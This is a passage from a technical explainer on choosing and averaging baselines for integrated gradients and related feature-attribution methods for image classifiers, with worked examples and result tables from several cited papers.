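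## Choosing a single baseline image

Picking a baseline for integrated gradients is similar to choosing what to overwrite removed pixels with in a deletion test. The baseline defines what it means for a pixel to be absent, so it determines what the attributions explain. With a black baseline, they explain why the picture scores higher than a black image, while with a blurred copy of the picture, they explain what the fine detail added to the score.

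### What counts as absent

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses this problem under the name "missingness". Shapley values come from cooperative games, where a player can stay out of a coalition, so absence needs no further definition. A classifier's input features can't be left out this way, and any value chosen to represent absence may already mean something.

The paper's example is a model trained on patient data that include blood sugar. Zeros are a common baseline, but a blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor stand-in for missing information. Suppose the model's risk score falls steadily from 1 to 0 as blood sugar rises from 0 to 70, and stays at 0 above that. If only blood sugar differs from the baseline, completeness makes its attribution equal to the whole change in the score.

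| Patient's level | Risk score | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, baseline 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The patient with a blood sugar of 35 is in danger. Compared with a level of 0, this lowers the risk by 0.5, which is true but of little use to a doctor. Compared with a healthy level of 90, it raises the risk by 0.5. For the patient at 0, the zero baseline gives blood sugar no attribution, even though it explains the prediction.

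### Baseline blindness

A feature that equals its baseline value receives no attribution, however steep its slope, because the distance factor x_i − x′_i is zero, a problem called baseline blindness. Features close to the baseline are also at a disadvantage. With a black baseline, a pixel at 2% brightness needs an average slope 50 times as steep as a white pixel's to get the same attribution.

The effect applies to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has green and blue values of 0, so with a black baseline only its red channel can receive attribution, even if the classifier relies on the lack of green. A baseline of any other plain colour causes the same problem for features that match it.

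Giving no attribution to a feature that matches the baseline is correct if the baseline value really means that something is missing, but it is a fault when the value carries information, as black does in a photograph of a killer whale. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for such a photograph leaves out the black parts of the whale.

Guided IG also gives zero attribution to any pixel whose baseline value equals its input value, because that pixel never changes along the path. Adding anchors does not help, because they lie on the straight path, where the pixel has that same value.

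A classifier that detects a dark object on a bright background shows how much the baseline can matter. Its score is F(x1, x2) = (1 − x1)·x2, where x1 is an object pixel and x2 is a background pixel. At the input (0, 1), the object is black, the background is white, and the score is 1.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution of object pixel | Attribution of background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
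| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Most distant (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two pixels contribute equally to the contrast, but a black baseline attributes all of it to the background pixel and a white baseline attributes all of it to the object pixel. Guided IG gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients for each baseline, because only one pixel changes value along the path.

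### Checking the baseline's score

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline scores near zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to roughly the image's score, so the user can read them as a breakdown of that score without mentioning the baseline.

This check makes sense for probabilities but not for logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no special meaning.

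Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, so that whatever appears in the map comes from the input. An image can pass the check and still contain signal. Their example is a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed alteration that gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If it were the baseline for an elephant photograph, the attributions could reflect the altered microscope as well as the elephant. Sundararajan and colleagues consider both a black image and random noise suitable, and note that black may show edges more cleanly.

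Other researchers want a baseline for which the classifier gives every class the same probability, which can conflict with the goal of a near-zero score. If a classifier only distinguishes tumours from healthy tissue, equal probabilities are 0.5 each, while a tumour probability near 0 means a healthy-tissue probability near 1. With 1,000 classes the conflict mostly disappears, because equal probabilities are 0.001 each.

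### Plain colours

A black image is the usual baseline for photographs. It contains no objects, it is easy to reproduce, and most published results use it, but it works badly for dark objects. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, changed the brightness or saturation of photographs and found that integrated gradients with a black baseline missed dark features such as a boat's hull. A black image can also be an ordinary input. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, gives the example of a classifier that separates black images from white ones.

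A white baseline has the same advantages as a black one, but it is blind to bright features instead of dark ones. No pixel value is close to both black and white, so comparing the attribution maps from the two baselines is a simple test for this blindness.

Software usually rescales pixels before classification, so an array of zeros may not be black. Tan rescaled handwritten digits so that black was −0.42 and white was 2.82, which made zero a dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet subtracts an average colour, so zero is close to mid-grey.

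Rescaling can also change the attributions if the baseline stays fixed. Tan repeated an earlier experiment that added the same amount to every pixel and adjusted the network to compensate. The attributions changed with a baseline of zeros, but stayed the same when Tan shifted the baseline too. Users should therefore choose the baseline as an image and preprocess it the same way as the photograph.

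The dataset mean can be either one average colour or the pixel-by-pixel average of all training images. It is closer to typical inputs than a black or white image. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which mean baselines gave better results than zeros. But pixels that match the mean receive no attribution, and if one class dominates the dataset, the mean image may resemble that class.

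### A test with known answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested baselines on a network when they already knew which features it used. They set its weights by hand because training on a designed dataset does not guarantee that a network will use the intended features. One network they trained reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of the images.

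Their main network finds the most common colour among several coloured patches on a dark grey background. It counts the pixels of each target colour and uses the counts as logits, so the result depends on every patch pixel but not on the background. The network also reacts unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, to imitate how trained networks treat unfamiliar images.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on patch pixels. Recall is the average absolute attribution of those pixels after rescaling the map to run from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues required an F1 of at least 0.5.

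Integrated gradients passed with the true background colour as the baseline, (20, 20, 20) on a scale of 0 to 255, and failed with black, (0, 0, 0). This difference of 8% of the brightness range changed the result, mostly by lowering precision. Background pixels that match the baseline have a distance factor of zero and receive no attribution, but they differ from a black baseline by 20 in every channel, so they can receive some.

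Small attributions over a large background are enough to fail the test. Suppose an image has 100 patch pixels with an average absolute attribution of 0.5 and 900 background pixels with an average of 0.1. The patch pixels account for 50 of the total attribution of 140, so precision is 0.36, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.42. If the background attributions were zero, precision would rise to 1 and F1 to 0.67.

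Baseline blindness helps in this experiment because pixels of the baseline colour are empty, and most photographs have no colour that marks empty pixels. The experiment shows that a slightly wrong baseline can spoil an otherwise sound method, but not how to find the right baseline for a trained classifier.

### Blurred, noisy and most distant images

People readily understand that a heavily blurred copy of the photograph is missing information. However, a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so the map highlights edges and texture more than smooth areas. Blurring also preserves broad patches of colour. If a classifier recognises lemons by their yellow, the blurred copy may score almost as high as the original, leaving little to attribute. Choi and colleagues add that classifiers trained on blurred images can be at least as confident about a blurred baseline as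 about the original. They found that this baseline produced no meaningful map when the photograph itself was blurred.

Random noise avoids favouring one colour across the whole image. But if each value is drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1, it has up to a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of the photograph's value. In an image with 150,528 features, this could leave about 15,000 of them with almost no attribution, and a new draw would affect different ones. Averaging over many draws reduces the problem. Gaussian noise centred on the photograph leaves the object recognisable if the spread is small, and approaches uniform noise if the spread is very large and the values are restricted to the valid range.

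The most distant image sets every feature to whichever end of its range is farther away. On a scale from 0 to 1, each feature then moves by at least 0.5, so none gets zero attribution merely because it matches the baseline. However, the baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph. A dark beetle on a bright background becomes a bright beetle on a dark one, with its outline intact. Small differences can also become large ones, because a value of 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and a value of 0.51 has a baseline of 0.

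*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several of these options on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how fast the score fell. Uniform noise did well, and so did the blurred baseline, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A baseline may therefore do better when it and the test represent missing pixels in the same way. The paper does not name a best baseline.

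### Baselines computed from the classifier

A baseline that looks empty to a person can still carry information for the classifier, so several researchers use the classifier itself to find a baseline.

Tan looks for the image on which the classifier's probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The earlier cat, dog and car probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83. The maximum for three classes is 1.10, when each class has a probability of 1/3. The search starts from some image and repeatedly changes it to raise the entropy. The result does not depend on the photograph being explained, so the same baseline can be used for every prediction by that classifier.

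Tan simplified the search by giving every feature in the baseline the same value. On small artificial tables with known relevant features, the value with the highest entropy was close to the one that gave the most accurate attributions. The relevant features of handwritten digits were not known, so Tan compared each map with a combination of maps from several other methods. The best baselines tended to follow the entropy peak, but did not match it exactly for two of the four networks. The digit test measures agreement with other methods, which could make the same errors.

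An image can also have high entropy without being empty. For example, a picture with equally strong evidence for a cat, a dog and a car would have the maximum entropy for those three classes.

Morasso and colleagues look for a baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. They want the boundary point nearest the input, as long as it lies within the range of the data. They argue that the classifier has not learned anything reliable far from the data, and that a path from a distant point may cross the boundary several times.

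Their algorithm finds boundary points as follows.

1. Start from a training example and compute its probability.
2. Choose a random training example from the class that the classifier currently considers less likely.
3. Move towards that example. The fraction of the distance to cover is the gap between the current probability and 0.5, so a probability of 0.9 gives a move of 40%. Optionally, shrink the moves as the search goes on to prevent loops.
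4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability is close enough to 0.5.

After many such searches, the user takes the boundary point closest to the input. On two artificial datasets with two features each, the points found matched the boundary computed by an exact method. The researchers also tested a dataset with three features and simulated brain images, but no real data.

Getting only positive attributions from the nearest boundary point has been counted as a success, but in a linear model this happens automatically. For example, if a classifier's logit is 3·x1 − 2·x2, the input (1, 1) has a logit of 1, and the nearest boundary point is (10/13, 15/13). With that point as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes 9/13 to x1 and 4/13 to x2, even though x2 has a negative weight.

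| Baseline | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Nearest boundary point, (0.77, 1.15) | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Both baselines have a logit of 0, so both lie on the boundary. The shortest path from the boundary to the input changes each feature in the direction that raises the logit, so no attribution can be negative. For any input, the ratio of the attributions is 9 to 4, the ratio of the squared slopes. The nearest boundary point shows which features could most easily change the decision, but it does not show when a feature's current value counts against the class.

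With photographs, a further difficulty is that the nearest point on the decision boundary may look just like the original, because very slight alterations can change an image classifier's decision.

Choi and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each photograph. They copy the network and make the copy worse at classifying the photograph by moving its weights one step in the direction that most increases its error. Then they alter the photograph until the original network's probabilities for the altered image match the changed copy's probabilities for the real one. They use the altered image as the baseline for ordinary integrated gradients on the original network.

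On ImageNet, this method had the highest insertion score for all six networks tested. With ResNet-18, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.36 for Guided IG and 0.26 for integrated gradients. Choi and colleagues also measured how well the total attribution of a random group of pixels predicted the effect of removing the group. With ResNet-18, the correlation was only 0.12, but Guided IG (0.07) and integrated gradients (0.06) did worse. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, Guided IG had a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for this method.

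This baseline probably does not represent absence. The algorithm as published fixes the total size of the alteration, which the experiments set to 0.25. Across 150,528 features, the typical change is 0.0006 per feature. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about one sixth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The baseline would then be almost identical to the photograph, as with the disguised microscope in the earlier warning. The attributions would show which slight changes lower the classifier's confidence, rather than which parts of the photograph produced the score.

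### An image of another class

The baseline can also be a real example of a different class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for whole-slide images, which are very large scans of tissue. Software cuts each scan into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses instead of pixels.

The researchers rejected the usual options for such data. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning, the dataset mean favours the dominant class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide under study. For a slide with a tumour, they sampled patches from 30 slides without one. The attributions then show what distinguishes this tissue from healthy tissue, which is close to what a pathologist would want to know.

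Every path method in the comparison used this baseline, so the results can't show whether it works better than the other baselines. The path methods can still be compared with the plain gradient, which needs no baseline. The score in the table measures how soon a classifier recognises a tumour slide as patches from that slide replace patches from healthy slides, starting with the patches that have the highest attribution.

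| Classifier | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients, opposite-class baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Simple network | 0.961 | 0.962 |

On these slides from a breast cancer dataset, integrated gradients did not measurably outperform the plain gradient. Vu and colleagues' own method scored higher, at 0.950 on CLAM, but it also changes the quantity being attributed.

Using a photograph as the baseline creates two further problems. An ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes to choose it from, and each gives a different comparison. Also, if the input shows a cat and the baseline shows a dog, the difference between them contains the outlines of both animals, so parts of the dog can appear in the map for the cat.

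### How the path affects sensitivity to the baseline

The effect of the baseline also depends on the path. Kim and colleagues tested this in their work on Spectral Integrated Gradients, which adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail.

The method treats the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a table of numbers, one table per colour channel. Singular value decomposition splits each table into a sum of simple patterns, and each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength. Strong patterns usually capture large shapes and weak ones capture texture and noise. If σ_1 is the largest singular value, pattern i begins to appear at

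s_i = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_i/σ_1)

and is complete at s_i + ω. The recommended setting is ω = 0.4. The strongest pattern then grows from the start of the path to 0.4, a pattern half as strong grows from 0.3 to 0.7, and the very weakest grow from about 0.6 to 1. With ω = 1, all patterns grow together and the path is straight. The path depends on the two images but not on the classifier.

Unlike integrated gradients and Guided IG, this method can give attribution to a pixel that equals the baseline. For example, a four-pixel image might have values of 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, with a black baseline. The strongest pattern brightens the bottom right pixel to about 0.41, and the weaker one returns it to 0. If the classifier's slope differs between these two changes, the pixel receives a non-zero attribution. This reduces baseline blindness, but the attribution comes from an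 unnecessary change in the pixel's brightness, so it may not be correct.

Kim and colleagues computed DiffID with three baselines for 500 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 classifier.

| Method | Zeros | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.032 |

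Spectral Integrated Gradients was the least sensitive to the baseline, and Guided IG was about half as sensitive as ordinary integrated gradients. The baseline also changed the ranking of the methods. Spectral Integrated Gradients ranked first with the all-zero and blurred-image baselines, but Guided IG ranked first with the mean-colour baseline. With the blurred-image baseline, ordinary integrated gradients ranked above Guided IG.

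For integrated gradients, replacing the black (all-zero) baseline with a blurred copy of the image raised DiffID by 0.147, while keeping the black baseline and switching to Guided IG raised it by only 0.098. Researchers who compare methods using only a black baseline may therefore attribute to the path an improvement that a different baseline could also have provided.

A small range does not prove that the maps are the same or faithful. Two different maps can have equal DiffID scores, and a method that did not use the baseline would have a range of zero. The insertion and deletion scores behind DiffID are also unreliable when unfamiliar images affect a classifier's output unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by insertion score and by the known answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 when unfamiliar colours did not affect their network's output,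 but only 0.02 when they did. For the deletion score, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

No baseline suits every classifier and picture, but the following procedure catches the most common mistakes.

1. Write down the comparison as a question, such as "Why does this slide score higher for tumour than healthy tissue does?" Choose a baseline that matches it.
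2. View the baseline as an image, with the preprocessing undone, to make sure that "black" is really black and that no object is visible.
3. Record the baseline's probability for the target class and its most likely class. If the classifier confidently sees another object, reject the baseline unless the question is about that class.
4. Mark the features that lie within 5% of their range from the baseline. If they cover much of the object or anything else of interest, the map cannot show whether those areas matter.
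5. Repeat the attribution with a baseline that has different blind spots, such as white after black, and keep the target class and the path method the same. Treat any region that appears in only one map as dependent on the comparison.
6. Report the baseline image, its preprocessing, the blur width or random seed if there is one, its score, and the results from every baseline tried. Choosing the map that looks best would favour agreement with human expectations over faithfulness.

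## Averaging over several baselines

A user with attribution maps from several baselines can report them separately or average them into one. The averaged map explains why the photograph scores higher than the baselines do on average, rather than why it scores higher than any one of them.

### Averages over a set and over a distribution

With n fixed baselines b_1 to b_n, the averaged attribution of feature i is

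Average_i = [IG_i(x, b_1) + IG_i(x, b_2) + … + IG_i(x, b_n)] / n

where IG_i(x, b) is the attribution from integrated gradients with baseline b. Each map sums to F(x) minus the score of its own baseline, so the average sums to F(x) minus the mean score of the baselines. If the photograph scores 0.90, a black image 0.02 and a white image 0.10, the averaged attributions sum to 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84.

Averaging the attribution maps from several baselines can give a different result from averaging the baseline images and computing one map. In the earlier contrast detector, F(x1, x2) = (1 − x1)·x2 at the input (0, 1), a black baseline gave all the credit to the background pixel and a white one gave it all to the object pixel. Averaging these two maps gives each pixel 0.5, which matches their equal roles and sums to the full score of 1. Using the average of the two images, mid-grey, as the baseline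 gives each pixel only 0.375, because the grey image already scores 0.25. The two procedures agree in a linear model, where each attribution is a weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

The baselines can also come from a probability distribution D, such as random noise or the training photographs. The attribution is then the expected value of IG_i(x, b) with b drawn from D.

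### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, noticed that the integral along the path is itself an average over positions α between 0 and 1. They merged the two averages into one and called the result expected gradients:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − b_i) × ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i]

E stands for the expected value when b is a random draw from D and α is a uniform random draw from 0 to 1. The estimator needs one gradient per draw:

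1. Draw a baseline b from D and a position α.
2. Mix the two images to get b + α(x − b), and compute the gradient of the target-class score there.
3. Multiply each feature's slope by x_i − b_i.
4. Repeat k times with new draws, and average the products.

With k = 100, this procedure uses 100 baselines and computes 100 gradients. Running integrated gradients from each of those baselines, with 100 steps per path, would take 10,000 gradients.

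The completeness statement is

Σ_i EG_i(x) = F(x) − E[F(b)]

Erion and colleagues describe completeness more loosely, as attributions summing to the output for the sample, which is true only if the model's average output over the baselines is zero. The equation also holds only for the exact expectation, so any finite number of draws leaves a gap, because both the baselines and the positions are random. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that expected gradients closed this gap more slowly than integrated gradients as the number of samples grew.

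Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training, so they needed an estimator that took little compute. They added a penalty to the training objective, for example on large differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions. Earlier work had found that doing this with integrated gradients could make training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, a single draw per training image was enough, since the errors average out over many training steps. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the penalty more than doubled accuracy on very noisy pictures but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.85 on clean ones. A map of one photograph has no training steps to average over, so Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for the maps they displayed.

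They also compared attribution methods on 18 benchmarks that keep or remove features of synthetic data. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, usually by a few percent. The reported p-value of 0.00007 comes from treating the 18 results as independent coin flips. But the benchmarks share the same synthetic data and differ mainly in how they mask features, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

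### Where the blindness goes

Averaging does not always remove baseline blindness. If a pixel contributes 2x to the score, where x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), its attribution is 2x with a black baseline and 2(x − 1) with a white one. The average is 2x − 1, so a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) gets zero attribution even though it contributes 1 to the score.

| Pixel value | Black baseline | White baseline | Average | Average of absolute values |
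|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Black and white pixels now receive attribution, but a mid-grey pixel receives none, even though the classifier gives it the same weight.

Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1 in every row. This removes the blind spot but also the sign, so the map no longer shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the score. It also breaks completeness, since the signed change to be explained is −1, 0 or 1. For a pixel with a linear effect on the score, the result is half the absolute weight whatever the pixel's value, so the map shows only the size of the slope.

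In a real network, a mid-grey pixel usually receives some attribution. Its value rises by 0.5 on the path from black and falls by 0.5 on the path from white, so the two contributions cancel only if the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel is the same on both paths. The averaged attribution is a quarter of the difference between those slopes, which can be small even when both are steep.

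### Sampling error and the choice of distribution

If a pixel's attribution varies between random baselines with standard deviation s, the average over n independent baselines has a typical error of s/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many baselines.

Averaging over more baselines makes an attribution less noisy, but it doesn't help in choosing the distribution to draw them from. Suppose the linear pixel has a value of 0.75 and each baseline value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected attribution is 0.5, and with a single baseline the standard deviation is 0.58. It falls to 0.14 with 16 baselines and to 0.06 with 100. If the baseline values were drawn only from the darker half of the range, the expected attribution would be 1.0, and more draws would bring the estimate closer to that value instead.

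*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises this objection, that choosing a distribution may only postpone the problem of choosing a baseline. On theoretical grounds, it favors drawing baselines from the training data. Supervised learning assumes that new pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so a training picture is a plausible guess at what the pixels might otherwise have been. The attributions then explain why this picture scores higher for "goldfinch" than a typical training picture does. Each baseline still contains some other object, whose outlines fade from the map only when there are enough draws.

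Noise baselines avoid such outlines but treat neighbouring pixels as independent, which they are not in photographs. The article suggests that this may produce smoother maps, because the network can no longer use one pixel as a substitute for its neighbours. With Gaussian noise centred on the photograph, the expected gradients method is nearly the same as SmoothGrad. In the article's pixel-removal test, training images and uniform noise were among the best baselines. However, every method used 500 samples, and averages over distributions need more samples to converge than a single fixed image does.

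### Combining averaging with Guided IG

The path in Guided IG depends on the baseline, so each baseline needs its own run.

1. Fix the target class, the score, the number of steps, the fraction of features to move and the number of anchors.
2. List the baselines, or draw them from a distribution and record the random seed.
3. Run Guided IG from each baseline to the photograph. Check each map for completeness.
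4. Average the signed attributions, feature by feature and channel by channel. Take absolute values only for display.
5. Compare the maps from different baselines before trusting their mean. With random baselines, divide each pixel's standard deviation by √n to estimate the sampling error.

Expected gradients can compute the gradient at any position α on a straight path without visiting the other positions. This shortcut does not carry over to Guided IG, because each point on a guided path depends on the gradients at earlier points. Sixteen baselines with 200 steps each therefore require 3,200 gradient computations, although the 16 runs are independent and can share a batch.

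Averaging and guiding correct different errors. In the earlier function G(x1, x2) = x1 + 4·x1·x2(1 − x2), the feature x2 has an effect only when it is partly faded, and integrated gradients wrongly gave it −0.67 at the input (1, 1). If we average over baselines with x1 = 0 and x2 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the attribution of x2 is still −0.56, so even an unlimited number of baselines removes only a sixth of the error. Guided IG gives x2 an attribution of 0 from each of these baselines, because it moves x2 first, while the slope of G with respect to x2 is zero. Changing the baseline can remove a blind spot, however, which guiding cannot do.

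### Several baselines in the 2021 tests

Kapishnikov and colleagues repeated their annotation test with a black baseline, the average over black and white baselines, and the average over two random images, and scored each by annotation AUC.

| Data and method | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception), integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet (Inception), Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
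| ImageNet (Inception), Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Open Images, integrated gradients | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Open Images, Guided IG, no anchors | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Open Images, Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.617 |
| Retina, integrated gradients | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retina, Guided IG, no anchors | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retina, Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

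On everyday photographs, averaging helped integrated gradients more than it helped Guided IG. With two random baselines, the lead of Guided IG with 20 anchors over integrated gradients shrank from 0.041 to 0.015 on ImageNet and from 0.067 to 0.017 on Open Images. When XRAI summed the attributions over image regions, unanchored Guided IG lost its lead on ImageNet, and both methods scored 0.843. Better baselines can therefore provide part of the improvement that guiding gives with a black baseline. The exception on ImageNet was averaging over a black and a white baseline, which widened Guided IG's lead.

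On retina images, every average in the table did worse than the black baseline alone, and unanchored Guided IG did little better than a random ranking. One possible reason is that most retina photographs have a black border, which gets no attribution with a black baseline but can get some with a white or random one. Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline, which fits the anchored results on everyday photographs but not the unanchored results on retina images.

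### Giving some baselines more weight

A plain average counts a poor baseline as much as a good one. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, weight each baseline by how well its map performs on the photograph in question. They compute an integrated gradients map from the baseline, rank the pixels, and find the number D of top-ranked pixels that they must mask to halve the class score. A smaller D suggests that the map found the important pixels, so the weight of baseline k is

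w_k = (1/D_k) / (1/D_1 + 1/D_2 + … + 1/D_n)

If three baselines need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 masked pixels, their weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The weighted attributions sum to the photograph's score minus the weighted mean of the baselines' scores. Linearity no longer holds, because the weights depend on the classifier.

A binary search finds D without trying every number of pixels. It assumes that masking more pixels never raises the score, which may not hold for a real network. The printed pseudocode also appears to swap the two branches of the search, so anyone who implements it should test it on a simple case.

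Tran and colleagues used six baselines: black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two random-noise images. They compared the weighted average with a plain average over the same baselines on seven networks.

| Mean over seven networks | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.0575 | 0.0428 |
| Overlap with the marked object (higher is better) | 0.4071 | 0.4554 |
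| Seconds per photograph | 0.60 | 3.45 |

The weighted average had the best deletion and overlap scores for every network. Its better deletion score is partly to be expected, because the weights themselves come from a deletion test. Overlap is a more independent check, although it measures agreement with people. Setting the weight of the worst baselines to zero changed both scores by no more than 0.0005, so those baselines contributed little.

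The benefit of weighting also depends on the rest of the method. With the noise-reduction method IDGI, replacing one baseline with an unweighted average over six raised overlap from 0.532 to 0.612, and weighting the average added only 0.008. Tran and colleagues did not test the weights on Guided IG, although the formula does not require a straight path.

### A reference prediction instead of a reference image

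*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a reference prediction, in which all classes have equal probability, instead of a chosen baseline image. An algorithm then finds an image that brings the classifier's prediction closer to this reference. The method extends Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, but gives each photograph its own path and endpoint.

The method first plans how the class probabilities should change. Because the probabilities sum to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. The method follows the shortest arc on the sphere from the current prediction to the reference, then squares the coordinates to get probabilities back. This route is a Fisher–Rao geodesic, the shortest path under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. For a two-class classifier that starts at 0.9 and 0.1 and moves to a reference of 0.5 and 0.5, the halfway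 point is 0.72 and 0.28, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 on a straight line.

The image then has to follow the plan.

1. Start from the photograph and take the next planned prediction as the target.
2. Compute a small change to the image that moves the prediction towards the target. Penalties favour smooth changes over speckle.
3. Limit the step so that neither the prediction nor the image changes too much.
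4. Multiply each feature's average slope over the step by its movement, and add the product to a running total.
5. Repeat for the remaining targets, then reverse the sign of the totals, because the path runs away from the photograph.

The image may never reach equal probabilities. Completeness holds only for the endpoint it reaches, so the attributions sum to the photograph's logit minus the endpoint's logit, apart from numerical error. The penalties also matter. In an example without them or the Fisher–Rao correction, the prediction changed a great deal, but the image still looked like the original and so still contained information.

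Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six networks and about 1,000 ImageNet photographs. FRInGe had the highest mean on five of the six networks on a version of the insertion score that also measures whether the share of attribution restored matches the share of confidence recovered. Blur IG led throughout on the ordinary insertion and deletion scores, perhaps because the test also removed pixels by blurring. The researchers tuned FRInGe's settings on some of the same photographs, partly to improve ordinary insertion and deletion, so its results on those two scores may be slightly inflated.

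Their tables also contain a comparison between guiding and averaging. Expected gradients used eight reference images with 16 steps each.

| Network | Insertion: integrated gradients | Insertion: expected gradients | Insertion: Guided IG | Deletion: integrated gradients | Deletion: expected gradients | Deletion: Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.675 | 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
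| ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.398 | 0.448 | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.147 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.481 | 0.482 | 0.527 | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.183 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.602 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.243 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.631 | 0.324 | 0.296 | 0.275 |
| VGG-19 | 0.450 | 0.423 | 0.468 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.148 |

Guided IG had the better mean in every row. Averaging over eight images improved deletion but did little for insertion.

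### Separating the baseline from the path

New path methods often change the baseline and the path together, so it is hard to tell which change improved the scores. Kavak and Wachinger separated the two by writing every path as a straight line plus a deviation from it.

Kavak and Wachinger tested methods that build the path with an image generator. Such a generator turns random noise into a picture, and running it backwards on a photograph recovers a noise image that leads to that photograph. The noise image becomes the baseline, and the images between it and the photograph form a curved path. Kavak and Wachinger replaced one part of this design at a time.

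| Version | Baseline | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Noise recovered from the photograph | Curved, from the generator |
| Straightened | Noise recovered from the photograph | Straight |
| Shuffled | Noise recovered from a different photograph | Straight |
| One Gaussian | One fresh noise image | Straight |
| 16 irregular | One fresh noise image | 16 paths on which each feature moves at its own random pace |
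| 16 Gaussian | 16 fresh noise images | One straight path from each |

The fresh noise has a mean of mid-grey and a standard deviation of half the pixel range. About 32% of the values fall outside the range and become fully dark or fully bright.

For each classifier, the tests used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 from a set of cat and dog breeds and 1,020 from a set of flowers. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. Every map explained the logit of the true class for a correctly classified photograph. Three of the nine metrics need marked objects and could not be used on the flower set, which lacks them, so each comparison produced 48 paired tests. The table counts the results that were statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing.

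| Comparison | Generator | First version better | No difference detected | Second version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightened against generated | Flow-matching | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straightened against generated | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled against straightened | Flow-matching | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled against straightened | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| One Gaussian against generated | Flow-matching | 23 | 20 | 5 |
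| One Gaussian against generated | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 Gaussian against 16 irregular | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

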